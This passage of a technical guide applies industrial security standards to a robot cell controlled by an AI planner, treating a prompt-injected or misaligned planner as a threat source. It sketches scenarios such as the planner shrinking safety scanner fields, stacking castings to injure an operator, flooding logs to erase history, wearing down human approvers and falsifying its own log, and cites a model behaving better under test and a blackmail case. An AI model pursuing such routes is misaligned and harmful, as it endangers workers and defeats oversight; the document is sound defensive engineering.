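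A zone's achieved level (SL-A) can reach its target (SL-T) even if one of its products has a lower capability level (SL-C). IEC 62443-3-3 allows a documented compensating countermeasure elsewhere in the system to make up the difference. For example, if the robot controller doesn't support a second login factor for technicians, a gateway in front of it can provide one.

A target can be a single number or a vector with one number for each foundational requirement, in their usual order:

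SL-T(zone) = (FR 1, FR 2, FR 3, FR 4, FR 5, FR 6, FR 7)

Each entry is a level from 0 (no requirements) to 4. A single number sets the same level under every heading, which suits an outsider who has to get past every control. The planner has already passed some of these controls but not others.

### The detailed risk assessment

If the initial risk is higher than the company tolerates, the assessor goes on to a detailed assessment. This cell needs one because the worst outcome is an arm hitting a person at full speed. IEC divides the detailed assessment into 13 steps, ZCR 5.1 to 5.13, and the first six lead to the target security level.

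ZCR 5.1 calls for a list of threats, with each source's capability, the assets at risk and the threat vectors. IEC defines a threat vector as the "path or means by which a threat source can gain access to an asset", so the access an attacker starts with, which is missing from the security levels, can be recorded under threat vectors. A note to the definition of a threat includes individuals who modify protection parameters "contrary to security policy", whether they mean to or not. This describes the scanner change almost exactly, and it doesn't require a break-in. The note mentions only individuals, but as an example, so it doesn't rule out a planner.

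In ZCR 5.2, the assessor looks for vulnerabilities, which can be weaknesses in a system's design, operation or management. An account with more rights than its user needs is one such vulnerability.

ZCR 5.3 deals with consequences. In VDMA's summary of the example scale in part 3-2, category A includes deaths, B includes injuries that cause lost working time, and C covers minor effects. VDMA rates the edge device in its example plant as low for health and safety. That rating would be wrong for this cell, where the edge computer commands an arm beside a person. VDMA tells readers to adjust its ratings to their own plant.

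The hardest step is estimating likelihood, in ZCR 5.4. The factors IEC lists are the source's motivation and capability, the history of similar threats, known vulnerabilities and the attractiveness of the target. A misaligned planner's motivation is unknown, and the history of similar threats is short and comes from software agents. ISAGCA also counts vulnerabilities that people exploit unknowingly through error, which is the nearest match for a faulty planner. VDMA finds the standard's guidance on likelihood rather abstract and borrows a method from the car industry that judges how feasible an attack is. One of its criteria is the attacker's potential entry points, so the estimate again depends partly on access.

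In ZCR 5.5, the assessor combines likelihood and impact into a risk, and in ZCR 5.6 sets the target security level. In the remaining steps, the assessor takes existing countermeasures into account, recalculates the risk and adds more countermeasures if necessary.

VDMA lists employees as a threat source. It rates their skill as low to medium but considers them especially dangerous because of their access. A misaligned planner would have an employee's access and an expert's skills, so the assessor should list it as a separate threat source.

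### Two threat entries for the cell

The scores below are illustrative. Likelihood runs from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain) and severity from 1 to 3. Risk is their product, and the pump company tolerates a risk of up to 4.

| | Hijacked planner | Misaligned planner |
|---|---|---|
| Threat source | Someone outside who writes text that the planner reads | The planner |
| Capability | Generic skills, plus whatever the planner can do | Expert with computers, with persistence that depends on its memory |
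| Threat vector | Order note or crate label, then the planner's account | Its own account, and any network route from the edge computer |
| Vulnerability | The model can follow data as instructions, and the gripper opens anywhere | The safety controller's port accepts connections from the edge computer |
| Worst consequence | A casting bounces into the operator, who needs time off work (2) | The arm hits the operator at full speed and may kill them (3) |
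| Unmitigated likelihood | 4 | 1 or 2 |
| Unmitigated risk | 8 | 3 or 6 |

The assessor should grade a hijacked planner by the planner's skills, not the outsider's, unless the model has no way to use those skills. Judged by the outsider's skills, this would be an SL 2 threat, since anyone who can type a sentence into an order can try to hijack the planner. But the outsider doesn't need to know how to reach a safety controller. They can write a note asking the planner to keep the cell on schedule by any means available, which leaves the expert work to the model.

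The misaligned planner's risk score depends on a guess about likelihood. With a likelihood of 1, the risk is 3, and the company can ignore it. With a likelihood of 2, the risk is 6, and the company has to act. No published evidence shows which likelihood is correct.

One solution is to borrow an assumption from the initial risk assessment, which, according to ISAGCA, sets the threat likelihood to one, or certainty. The assessor can keep that assumption for the misaligned planner and estimate only whether an attempt would succeed, so that the score depends on the design of the cell rather than on anyone's opinion of the model. Without countermeasures an attempt would almost certainly succeed, so the risk is 5 × 3 = 15. With a firewall, separate accounts and a second login factor, the likelihood score might fall from 5 to 1 and the risk to 3.

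The drawback is that this score isn't comparable with the others in the file, because a ransomware entry includes an estimate of how often criminals try and this one doesn't. The assessor should mark it as conditional, especially because the pump company's management, which has to approve the assessment under ZCR 7.1, needs to know that the 15 isn't a forecast.

### What the series does about insiders

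The security levels in IEC 62443 don't cover insiders, but the series does define an inside attack. The definition dates from 2009 and comes from part 1-1, which sets out the terms and models for the whole series. The 2024 edition of part 2-1, the part for plant owners, uses part 1-1's terms and contains most of the measures against insiders.

These measures matter for the technical levels too. Part 3-3 assumes that the owner already runs a security programme under part 2-1, so its login and network requirements assume that somebody has checked and trained the people who hold accounts. If those measures don't work on a planner, its account lacks part of the protection that the technical requirements rely on.

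Part 2-1 requires background checks (ORG 1.2). The counterpart for a model would be the developer's published test results, any record of incidents and the integrator's own trials. This evidence is weaker than a background check because a model may recognise a test and behave better during it, whereas a person's employment record covers years in which they weren't thinking about the check. The evidence also goes out of date whenever the vendor changes the model.

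Training (ORG 1.4 and 1.5) corresponds to the vendor's training of the model and the operator's written instructions. Both affect behaviour, but neither is dependable, as the replays with Claude Mythos 5 showed.

Sanctions have no real counterpart for an AI planner, and part 2-1 has no separate requirement for them. A technician who sabotages a machine risks dismissal and prosecution, but a planner that starts afresh with each work order faces no later consequences. Threatening a model with replacement could even backfire, as it did in the blackmail scenario. The company can penalise the vendor through the contract, which may make the vendor more careful but doesn't deter the planner.

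Revoking access (USER 1.2, on removing user identities) works better on a planner than on a person in some ways, because a dismissed technician still knows the plant and has friends there. Once disconnected, a planner keeps only what the vendor stored and any passwords or notes it left on the edge computer. Technicians have to clear those passwords and notes.

VDE Verlag's *Concepts of IEC 62443* warns about an administrator's account that stays active after the administrator leaves the company, a threat it calls "very difficult to defend". A similar problem arises when the vendor replaces its cloud model overnight and the new model uses the old one's account. The integrator can prevent this by tying the account to a named model version and suspending the account when the version changes, though this causes some downtime after updates.

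Part 2-1 also has requirements on separation of duties (USER 2.2) and multiple approvals (USER 2.3). These carry over to an AI planner as long as the second approver is a person or conventional software, because a second copy of the same model could share the first one's aim.

### Whether a higher level would help

The planner's capabilities alone suggest SL 3, or SL 4 if the vendor's computing power is counted. Claude Mythos completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, and the agents in the 2026 incidents worked for up to 34 hours. On those facts, the planner has sophisticated means and the relevant skills. This reasoning follows the definitions, and an auditor would have little reason to object to it.

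The opposing view is that a higher security level only strengthens barriers the planner has already passed. The draft amendment supports this for FR 1, whose levels 2 to 4 concern "intentional unauthenticated access". The planner authenticates with a valid credential, so no level of FR 1 prevents it from dropping a casting.

The result changes when the planner tries to shrink the scanner field, because it has no account on the safety controller. At level 1, the draft has no criteria for authenticating other machines, so the safety controller could accept a connection from the edge computer without authenticating it. From level 2, the controller must authenticate it. Level 2 doesn't help if the planner has found a technician's password, but level 3 requires multifactor authentication for human users, and level 4 has the same requirement.

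The choice of second factor also matters. CENELEC's examples include location and certificates, and a program running on a computer inside the cell might be able to supply both. A one-time code from a device the technician carries would be much harder for it to get, but the code doesn't help if the planner can take over a session after the technician has logged in.

Both sides are partly right, because the planner is an insider on the robot controller and an outsider to the safety controller. Its skill is a good reason to require SL 3 for the safety controller. On the robot controller, where the planner already has rights, the assessor needs to decide what those rights should be, and choosing a higher security level doesn't settle that. One exception is dual approval, which the draft requires at level 4 and which restrains even a user with valid rights.

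Using a granted right can be a "violation", although the opposing side argues otherwise. IEC's definition of a vulnerability refers to violating a system's "integrity or security policy", and a policy can forbid actions that an account is technically able to take, such as opening the gripper above the operator. If nobody has written such a rule, the objection holds. Any sensible policy will still permit some harmful behaviour, such as choosing the slowest sequence of castings all day.

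### Target levels for the cell

The following targets are also illustrative and assume that the planner, the robot controller and the safety controller are in separate zones. *IEC 62443* gives SL 2 as the usual target for control zones and SL 2 or 3 for safety zones. This is a reasonable starting point, although the site carries a warning not to rely on it for compliance. An arrow shows how an entry changes when the assessor assumes that the planner is hostile.

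| Foundational requirement | Planner zone | Control zone | Safety zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | 2 | 2 → 3 | 2 → 3 |
| Use control | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| System integrity | 2 | 2 | 2 → 3 |
| Data confidentiality | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Restricted data flow | 2 → 3 | 2 → 3 | 2 → 3 |
| Timely response to events | 1 → 2 | 1 → 2 | 2 |
| Resource availability | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Authentication stays at level 2 in the planner zone because stronger logins would keep other people off the edge computer but wouldn't restrain the planner. In the control zone, level 3 makes it harder for the planner to use a technician's password. It also requires the robot controller to identify each connected program or device uniquely, so the log can show which commands came from the planner. In the safety zone, authentication is the main barrier if the network separation fails.

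System integrity rises only in the safety zone, where an unnoticed change to a setting could kill someone. Restricted data flow rises in every zone because level 3 includes the ability to cut a zone off from outside communication, which technicians need to isolate a suspect planner quickly. The response entries rise to 2 because part 3-3 requires continuous monitoring from level 2 upward.

Data confidentiality stays at 1 because little of the cell's data would cause harm if leaked. Availability can stay at 1 in the planner zone as long as the robot controller has a stored program it can run without the planner.

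The assessor should leave the security level for use control at 2 in every zone, even though use control covers authenticated users. Level 3 would add checks on the planner's rights but wouldn't limit where the gripper may open. The assessor should write those limits into the requirements specification under SR 2.1. For changes to the scanner fields, the integrator can add dual approval as a separate requirement without raising the level to 4.

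Some integrators will prefer to specify SL 3 throughout because it is simpler to write in a purchase order. This would raise 15 of the 21 entries above the hostile-planner targets in the table and make the equipment more expensive, but the planner could still drop the casting.

The vendor's cloud model gets no vector because the integrator can't enforce one there. The conduits need targets of their own, and the conduit that carries motion commands should have at least the control zone's level for restricted data flow. The stronger login requirements shouldn't apply to the emergency stop, because an operator who sees the arm coming has no time to enter a code. CENELEC also considers it essential that authentication doesn't prevent local emergency actions.

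## Limiting what the planner's account may command

If the planner harms someone, it will probably do so with commands that its account permits, because those are the easiest to send. The integrator therefore has to decide what the account may do, which IEC 62443 covers under use control. In the draft amendment to part 4-2, a user can be a "human, software process or device", in CENELEC's words. The planner is a software process, so the requirements apply to it.

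Part 4-2 sets component requirements (CRs) for individual products, numbered to match the system requirements in part 3-3. The table gives the lowest security level at which each requirement applies. The product column follows the draft.

| Requirement | Systems (SR) | Products (CR) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2: identify and authenticate software and devices | 2 | 2 |
| 1.2 RE 1: identify each one uniquely | 3 | 3 |
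| 2.1: enforce the rights of human users | 1 | 1 |
| 2.1 RE 1: enforce the rights of software and devices too | 2 | 2 |
| 2.1 RE 2: map rights to roles | 2 | 2 |
| 2.1 RE 3: supervisor override | 3 | 3 |
| 2.1 RE 4: dual approval | 4 | 4 |
| 2.8: record security events | 1 | 1 |
| 2.8 RE 1 for systems: central audit trail | 3 | – |
| 2.8 RE 1 for products: option to switch logging off | – | 1 |
| 2.12: show which person took an action | 3 | 1 |
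| 2.12 RE 1: show which software or device took it | 4 | 4 |
| 3.6: put outputs into a predetermined state under attack | 1 | 1 |

The cell's target for use control is security level 2 in every zone. Level 2 requires authorization checks on software, but not a central audit trail or proof that the planner took a particular action. The integrator can add those two individually to the requirements specification without adopting level 3 or 4 throughout.

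### Identifying the planner

CENELEC accepts certificates, passwords, tokens or even location as ways to authenticate the sender of a command. An integrator who relies on the edge computer's network address authenticates the computer but not the program sending the command. A backup tool, a maintenance agent or any script the model writes would be treated as the planner if it ran on that computer.

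The control zone's level 3 target for authentication requires unique identification, so each program on the edge computer needs its own key, and the operating system must keep programs from reading one another's keys. The planner's key identifies only the planner software, so it doesn't reveal a change of cloud model.

### Enforcing the planner's rights

The base requirement of SR 2.1 covers authorization only for human users. Its first enhancement, required from security level 2, extends authorization to software and devices. A level 1 system could therefore check every technician's rights without restricting any program.

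The enhancement in CENELEC's draft covers all users, but its acceptance criterion mentions only "each identified and authenticated human user". This looks like a drafting slip, because the recommended evidence includes a description of how the product authorizes software. But an evaluator who follows the criterion literally could pass a robot controller without testing any software accounts. The integrator should ask for the description of software authorization, then log in with the planner's credentials and try forbidden commands.

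Least privilege means giving each user only the rights its job requires. The 2019 edition of IEC's part 4-2 makes it a constraint common to all components, CCSC 3. Products should offer permissions fine enough for the system to apply the principle. CENELEC's draft deletes that clause but keeps least privilege in the first enhancement of CR 2.1, which applies from level 2 up. The deletion doesn't affect this cell, but it could leave buyers of level 1 products without the requirement.

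Permissions are often too coarse. If a robot controller offers only an operator role and an administrator role, the integrator can't grant permission to move the arm without also granting permission to change the program. Role mapping helps where the product supports it, although the requirement for it covers only human users. The integrator should build the planner's role from scratch, because a copy of the operator's role would probably include the right to reset stops.

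Supervisor override lets a supervisor raise a user's rights for a set time or sequence of events without closing the session. This makes sense for an operator in an emergency. But if the override also applies to the planner's session, the planner gains extra rights until the override expires, so the integrator should exclude software sessions from it.

Dual approval suits actions such as changing a critical set point, and CENELEC notes that designers don't normally use it for emergency shutdowns. Products may not support it. WinCC OA's *IEC 62443 FR*, a compliance table for control-room software, marks both dual approval and supervisor override "Fail". SEW-Eurodrive's *Fulfillment of the requirements (FR2)*, a drive maker's table for level 1, recommends compensating measures at system level even for basic authorization. Such a drive may accept commands from anyone who can reach it, so the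 planner must have no route to the drives that bypasses the robot controller.

### Permitted commands that cause harm together

An authorization check depends on the user u and the command c:

allowed(u, c) = yes or no

Whether the command hurts anyone also depends on the state of the cell and on what has happened before. CENELEC's guidance allows privileges to vary with the time of day, the location and the means of access, but these conditions describe the user's access, not the state of the machine. The draft grades use control at levels 2 to 4 by the risk that someone circumvents the privileges, and a planner that uses the rights it has does not circumvent them.

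Suppose the planner may return a casting to the crate, which it needs to do after a bad grip. It could then send the following commands:

1. Pick up a casting and put it back against the side of the crate where the operator stands.
2. Do the same with five more, stacking each on the last.
3. Move the arm to its rest position.
4. Report that the crate is ready for changing.

A planner could build an unstable stack using only commands that its account permits. When the operator walks up to the motionless arm and pulls a crate, the stack falls on their feet. A rule that the gripper may open only within 5 cm of whatever lies below it would allow all of these commands, and the safety controller has no motion to stop. A faulty planner that keeps retrying a bad grip could build the same stack by accident.

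Limiting the planner to tested tasks doesn't prevent this if one of them is "return casting to crate". Simulating every pair of tasks shows where the first task leaves the arm, but how the castings are stacked depends on where several tasks have left them. With 36 possible commands, there are 36¹⁰ sequences of ten, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, which is far too many to test, so the integrator has to limit the states that the commands can produce.

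### The command gateway

A command gateway is a small computer between the planner and the robot controller. It holds the only software account that can start motion, and the planner's account moves to the gateway. For each request from the planner, the gateway:

1. authenticates the planner software and looks up the current work order;
2. compares the type of command with a list of permissions;
3. checks the position, speed and gripper action against fixed ranges;
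4. reads the state of the cell from the robot controller and from sensors that the planner can't influence;
5. compares its counters, such as returns to the crate, with their limits;
6. sends the command or refuses it, and records the request, the state and the decision.

Project Navi, a company, proposes a similar arrangement for software development in its reply to a NIST consultation on AI agents. In its design, an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged program that does the work each run in a separate container. One company's proposal is not evidence that the arrangement works. In the cell, the gateway should run on separate hardware from the edge computer, because the planner may be able to run scripts on that computer.

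The fourth step is the hardest because the camera belongs to the planner zone, so the gateway can't rely on it to determine how the castings lie. An inexpensive light barrier at the rim of the crate would detect a tall stack. The gateway could also allow one return per casting and three per crate, then hold any further return until a person has looked.

Conditions can change after the gateway checks a command. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres during a two-second move. The gateway should therefore treat the move and the gripper opening as separate commands, and check just before the gripper opens that nobody is in the scanner's outer field. Safety limits must still hold regardless of which commands the gateway allows.

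Rate limits are easier to build. A common type allows at most this many commands in a period of t seconds:

N(t) = B + r × t

Here r is the steady rate and B is an allowance for short bursts. The cell needs 60 commands per four-minute tray, or 0.25 per second. With r set to that rate and B = 20, the planner can send at most 35 commands in any one minute. This limit stops rapid retries, but it doesn't stop a planner from stacking castings slowly.

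Refusals need their own limit because the planner learns something about the rules from each one. If each disguised request has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of three gets through is only about 3%. After the third refusal, the gateway should disconnect the planner until someone has read the log.

The drawback is that false refusals interrupt production. The cell processes about 900 commands an hour, so a rule that wrongly refuses one in 1,000 would interrupt production nearly every hour. At one in 100,000, it would do so about once every 14 eight-hour shifts, which a factory could probably accept. Until the rules are that accurate, the staff will be tempted to switch them off. The gateway is also a new target for attackers, and anyone who can edit its rules can remove the limits, so neither the planner nor the edge computer should be able to reach its settings.

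### Approval by a person

A person can catch problems that no rule covers, but can't keep reviewing carefully when requests are frequent. EEMUA 191, a British guide to industrial alarm systems, rates an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as very likely acceptable, and one every two minutes as likely to be over-demanding. Approving every tray would mean a request every four minutes, and judging a plan takes more thought than acknowledging most alarms.

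Suppose the reviewer studies ten requests per shift properly and waves the rest through. With three requests per shift, a harmful one always gets a proper look. With 120, one for each tray, its chance of getting one is

10 / 120 ≈ 8%

This assumes that a harmful request looks like all the others. A planner could lower the chance by asking more often, or by asking when the reviewer is busy. Over a month of 20 shifts, the reviewer would also approve 2,400 requests, nearly all harmless, and would reasonably come to expect the next one to be harmless.

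The gateway should refuse requests beyond a set number, so that the planner can't wear the reviewer down. The company can measure attention by occasionally planting bad plans that never reach the robot and counting how many the reviewers catch. The approval screen must be outside the planner zone. If it runs on the edge computer, a planner that can run scripts might approve its own request.

### Whose authority the planner uses

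When an operator types "clear the reject tray", the planner can act under its own account or the operator's. Sharing the operator's login, though convenient during commissioning, gives the planner every right the operator has, and the log then attributes the planner's actions to someone who may have been absent.

A separate account fixes the log, but it also lets a customer who has no rights on the robot move the arm by writing to the planner, which has those rights. Security engineers call a program that can be misused this way a confused deputy, a term from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. Filtering the customer's text helps, but the planner has the same rights whoever is asking.

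Delegation can narrow them. The planner receives a temporary credential for acting on someone's behalf, and may do only what all three of the following allow:

rights = rights(planner) ∩ rights(person) ∩ rights(order)

If the person is the sales clerk who entered the order, the result is empty and the arm never moves. The shift operator is a better choice. The operator releases a batch of orders, and the gateway issues each order a credential that expires when the tray is full. The operator then shares responsibility for the batch, so they need to see what they're releasing.

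A shared service account gives the planner rights it doesn't need. If the planner, the backup tool and a data collector log in as the same user, each gets the combined rights of all three. The log can't show which program moved the arm, and technicians may hesitate to suspend the planner's account because that would also stop the backups.

NIST, the US standards institute, worked on these problems throughout 2026. It published *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) in January. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, outlined a project to apply existing identity standards to AI agents. They seek comment on three open questions that the integrator also faces: how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable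 when deployed", whether an agent's identity should last or change with each task, and how to link an agent's action to a person's approval.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received over 600 formal responses. NIST staff have continued with a series of posts, including *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), on why agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NIST plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples, but the integrator shouldn't count on having it by March 2027.

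The planned work may also fit a factory poorly. Booth and colleagues propose office productivity, security analysis and software development as use cases. They leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. The vendor's cloud model arguably belongs in that group once the assessor lists it as a threat source.

Some of the standards they consider would still be useful in the cell. SPIFFE issues cryptographic identities to running programs, which would help separate the planner from other software on the edge computer. SCIM automates the creation and removal of accounts across systems, so one change could suspend a planner everywhere. Next Generation Access Control is the most interesting because it lets events trigger policy changes. In principle, it could revoke the planner's right to open the gripper when an operator steps into the outer field, so that authorization would depend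 on the state of the machine. This would first require connecting it to a robot controller.

Delegated credentials are usually tokens, pieces of data that grant access to whoever presents them. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from theft. The planner holds its token legitimately, however, so only a short token lifetime and narrow rights will restrain it. Vendors are also building controls around the agent. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that combines software controls with optional hardware monitoring. Such a product could add a layer of protection on the edge computer, but it wouldn't replace a gateway on separate hardware.

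### The permission table

MITRE ATT&CK's *Authorization Enforcement* (2020), an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques and defences, recommends giving the rights to read, manipulate and execute only to users who need them. Its examples of standard roles come from the electricity industry, so the integrator has to write the robot's permissions table from scratch. In the table below, "download" means copying a program to the robot controller.

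| Permission | Planner's account | Reason | Sign that the account is too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Positions, errors, stops and the current order | It needs these to plan, but not the safety settings or user list | It reads parameters that no task uses |
| Write | Target positions, speeds and gripper actions, through the gateway | This is its job | It writes to the controller directly |
| Start | Tasks in a released order; it may always request a stop | A person must check the cell before a restart | The arm resumes after a protective stop without anyone pressing reset |
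| Change mode | None | Someone at the cell has to see who is inside | The mode changes with nobody at the panel |
| Change limits | None, though it may request a lower speed within a command | Otherwise it could remove its own restrictions | The planner's account appears as the source of a change |
| Download program | None | A new program could replace the tested tasks | The program differs from the copy saved at handover |
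| Manage logs | None | It could hide what it did | Gaps in the record, or a changed retention period |

"Change mode" includes putting a device into firmware update mode, as well as switching between automatic and manual operation. MITRE ATT&CK lists activating firmware update mode among the techniques that authorization should prevent, since a device waiting for new firmware may not respond in an emergency.

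Accounts tend to gain rights during commissioning. If the planner reports "permission denied" close to a deadline, a technician may try granting it administrator rights, and nobody removes them once the planner works. A capable planner might also request more rights in a convincing diagnosis of its own failure. The integrator should give temporary rights an expiry date. Each month, the pump company can compare the rights the account has with those it has used, and remove any unused rights unless a rare task needs them. It should also unplug the edge computer and look for further activity under the planner's account, which would mean that something else is using its credentials.

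### Logs that the planner cannot alter

Under CR 2.8, each record includes the time, the source, and the event's category, type, identifier and result. That is enough to investigate a failed login, but if the robot stacks a casting on the operator's side, the record might contain only a successful command from a valid account, if the controller records motion commands at all. The integrator should have the gateway add the order number, model version, position and cell state.

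CENELEC's draft also requires every product, from level 1, to let an authorized user switch off security logging, probably because the Cyber Resilience Act calls for this option. In IEC 62443 a user can be a program, so the planner's account must never have this right. Requirement CR 3.9 protects records from unauthorized changes from level 2 and adds write-once storage at level 4, but it doesn't help if somebody has authorized the planner to write to the log.

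A planner can destroy records without any right to delete them. Many devices overwrite their oldest entries when storage is full, and CENELEC warns that an adversary could create a flood of events for this purpose. If the robot controller keeps 10,000 events and records 20 status requests per second from the planner, new entries will overwrite the whole history in just over eight minutes. The gateway and the robot controller should therefore copy each record immediately to a log server in a zone the planner can't reach. A one-way link works well because records only need to travel out. The clock that stamps the records should also be outside the planner zone, or the planner might be able to change the apparent order of events.

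The planner software may keep its own log, including the model's stated reasons. Investigators should treat this log as possibly false and check it against the gateway's record.

Non-repudiation means that someone who took an action can't credibly deny it later. For software, SR 2.12 requires this only at level 4. After an injury, though, the planner's vendor, the integrator and the pump company may all have reasons to blame each other. A signature on each command shows that it came from a holder of the planner's key. If the vendor's cloud also signs each plan, investigators can tell whether a harmful move came from the model or from something on the edge computer.

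### Outputs during an attack

SR 3.6 requires the system to put its outputs into a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation. CENELEC's options for products are to cut power, hold the last good value or switch to a fixed value. The wrong choice can injure someone. Cutting power may suit an arm with brakes, but some grippers open when they lose power and would drop the casting. Holding the last value keeps a closed gripper closed, but if the output is a speed, the arm keeps moving. The published edition of part 4-2 also lists a dynamic option, which depends on the current state. The draft leaves this option out but doesn't forbid it. It suits this cell best because it can stop the arm and keep the gripper closed if it is carrying something.

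Like authorization, the requirement doesn't catch a planner that sends only permitted commands, because those commands don't disturb normal operation. The integrator has to name the triggers, such as three refusals, an unexpected model version or a lost connection to the log server. When one occurs, the gateway stops accepting requests and the robot controller brings the arm to rest with the casting still gripped. A person then decides how to get the casting down.

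## Protecting the safety-related control system under IEC TS 63074 and ISO 10218

If the command gateway lets a harmful command through, the safety-related control system (SCS) still has to protect the operator. IEC TS 63074 deals with attacks that could disable the SCS. It covers the steps in a usable order: assessing the vulnerabilities, stating the assumed threats, choosing countermeasures, verifying them, informing the machine's user, and repeating the assessment when something changes.

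### The vulnerability assessment

The specification requires a vulnerability assessment, which starts by describing the devices it covers, such as a mobile panel or "any other device connected" to the SCS. In the first design, these include the edge computer because it shares a switch with the safety controller. Giving the planner its own zone removes that connection, but the assessment should still cover the edge computer. It still commands the robot controller, which is connected to the safety controller, and the specification's scope includes vulnerabilities that an attacker can reach "indirectly through the other parts of the machine".

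IEC points out that some vulnerabilities are accidental and others follow from intentional design choices. The shared switch was a design choice, presumably made to save the cost of a second switch.

An assessor who looks only at live connections would miss the backup files, which the planner could use to change the safety controller's settings without connecting to it. Suppose the integrator keeps a copy of those settings in a folder that the edge computer can write to, and the planner edits the copy to shrink the inner field from 1.5 metres to 0.5. The edit has no effect until the safety controller breaks months later and a technician, using a valid password and second factor, restores the altered settings to its replacement.

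Many safety controllers calculate a checksum over their settings. The integrator can print the original value in the safety file and have technicians compare it with the controller's current value after every restore. These checksums are often designed to catch accidental errors and may not detect deliberate tampering, so the backup should also be moved to a place where the planner can't write.

IEC TS 63074 also requires a description of the parts of the SCS that need protection. In the cell, these are the field sizes, the speed limit, the safety controller's program and firmware, and the scanner's signal.

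### The manufacturer's threat assumptions

A manufacturer usually knows too little about the factory to carry out the overall security assessment alone, so the IEC expects the manufacturer and the machine's user to do it together. The manufacturer may make assumptions about threats based on where it expects the machine to be installed. This works for threats that depend on the site, such as visitors with access to the cabinet, but the planner comes with the machine at every site. The integrator therefore can't leave the threat from the planner to the pump company as a local matter.

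Neither company knows the cloud model well. Annex C of IEC TS 63074 illustrates how information flows between device supplier, manufacturer, integrator and user. The planner's vendor fits best as a device supplier, and the integrator should ask it to describe what the software can access and what changes with each update.

The assumption that the planner could do anything needs wording precise enough to test. For this cell it could read: "The planner may send any message its connections allow, at any time and in any order, and may use any password or file it can read."

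### Whether the threat picture includes a planner

Most of the specification's examples suggest an attacker who comes from outside. Clause 6.3, new in the 2023 edition, has headings for portable devices, wireless communication, remote access and attack through a direct physical connection. A drawing in Annex A shows a safety device and the possible ways to access it. The planner differs from the attacker these examples probably bring to mind, because it needs neither an infected memory stick nor a stolen maintenance password.

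An integrator who wants to exclude the planner can cite the scope, which focuses on "intentional malicious actions". A planner that shrinks a scanner field to finish a tray on time is hardly malicious in the ordinary sense, and it is debatable whether it intends anything.

The wording of IEC TS 63074 better supports including an AI planner. The document explicitly excludes effects unrelated to safety, hardware manipulation such as rewiring, and physical bypass, but it describes intentional malice only as its "focus", which leaves room for other threats. Its introduction covers both internal and external threats and lists the reuse of third-party software as a reason for exposure. It also defines security to include preventing "unwanted" interference with a machine's intended operation, and such interference requires no malice.

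IEC also repeats the recommendation in IEC 62443-4-1 that a product's threat model should cover, among other things, trust boundaries, interacting external entities and third-party code. In this cell, the planner software is third-party code and the cloud model is an external entity. The assessor can draw a trust boundary between the edge computer and the robot controller.

The text therefore supports listing the planner as an internal threat to the SCS. This is easy to justify for a hijacked planner, since a malicious outsider may be steering it. Listing a misaligned planner is a permissible extension, but an integrator who omitted it wouldn't clearly be breaking any requirement.

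The dropped casting remains a problem under either reading, because dropping it doesn't involve the SCS. A note in the scope, which BSI reproduces, refers readers to IEC 62443 for attacks on the other parts of the control system, but it mentions only effects on productivity, performance and quality. An injury caused by an ordinary machine function therefore doesn't fit well under either the SCS procedure or the note. The integrator can solve this by making "the gripper stays closed while someone is in the inner field" a safety function. The equipment that holds the gripper closed then belongs to the SCS, and the whole procedure applies to it.

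### Countermeasures that could weaken the safety function

IEC TS 63074 covers the seven foundational requirements in under two pages, since the detail is in IEC 62443. Its own contribution is a rule that security countermeasures must not adversely affect a safety function. It gives response time as an example of what to investigate.

Suppose the integrator encrypts the scanner's signal, which adds 20 milliseconds. With a person walking at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm that approaches at the limited speed of 0.25, the distance between them shrinks during the delay by

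(1.6 + 0.25) × 0.02 = 0.037 m

The inner field must grow by about 4 cm, or the encryption will make the cell slightly less safe. Other countermeasures also have side effects, some of which the planner could exploit.

| Foundational requirement | Measure for the safety controller | Possible harm to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | Lock the account after five wrong passwords | The planner enters wrong passwords and locks the technicians out |
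| Use control | Key switch that must be on before settings can change | A technician leaves the key in |
| System integrity | Stop the arm if the settings' checksum changes | The arm stops with a casting above the crate |
| Data confidentiality | Encrypt the scanner's signal | Later protective stop |
| Restricted data flow | Firewall in front of the safety controller | Lost safety messages cause needless stops |
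| Timely response to events | Regular security scans of the network | A scan overloads an old controller |
| Resource availability | Limit the traffic the controller accepts | A flood of messages uses up the limit and delays genuine ones |

If the planner keeps causing needless protective stops, an operator may eventually cover the scanner or wedge a door switch to get the work done. IEC leaves physical bypass to other machinery standards, such as ISO 14119 on interlocks, so an assessor who follows TS 63074 alone could miss a planner whose stops lead an operator to bypass the protection. Counting protective stops per shift would give some warning.

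### Verification and information for the user

IEC requires verification that the countermeasures suit the overall risk assessment. The verification normally takes place where the machine will be used and can require the list of assumed threats. A test in the integrator's workshop is not enough, because the workshop lacks the factory's switches, login servers and backup folders.

To test the SCS against the planner, the testers should put a dummy in the cell and send the robot controller dangerous commands, such as full speed with the dummy in the outer field, a move to a position over the walkway, a restart without a reset, and opening the gripper with the dummy in the inner field. They should bypass the gateway, because it may refuse a command before it reaches the robot, and a passed test would then not show whether the SCS works. They should also measure the stopping time while the edge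 computer floods the network.

The user's documents should contain the assumed threats, the planner version, the settings' checksum, instructions for disconnecting the planner and a list of changes that require a new assessment. The pump company also needs to know when it becomes responsible for integration itself. Nelson Shea (2025), who chaired the working group that revised ISO 10218-2, explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the standard's requirements apply to the integration, whoever carries it out. If the pump company later connects a different planner, it takes on the integrator's tasks.

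### The cybersecurity clauses of ISO 10218

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, covers security briefly. In part 1, the design clause, 5.1.16, takes up less than a page, and clause 7.5.11 covers the instruction handbook. The matching clauses for whole cells are 5.2.16 and 7.5.23 in part 2.

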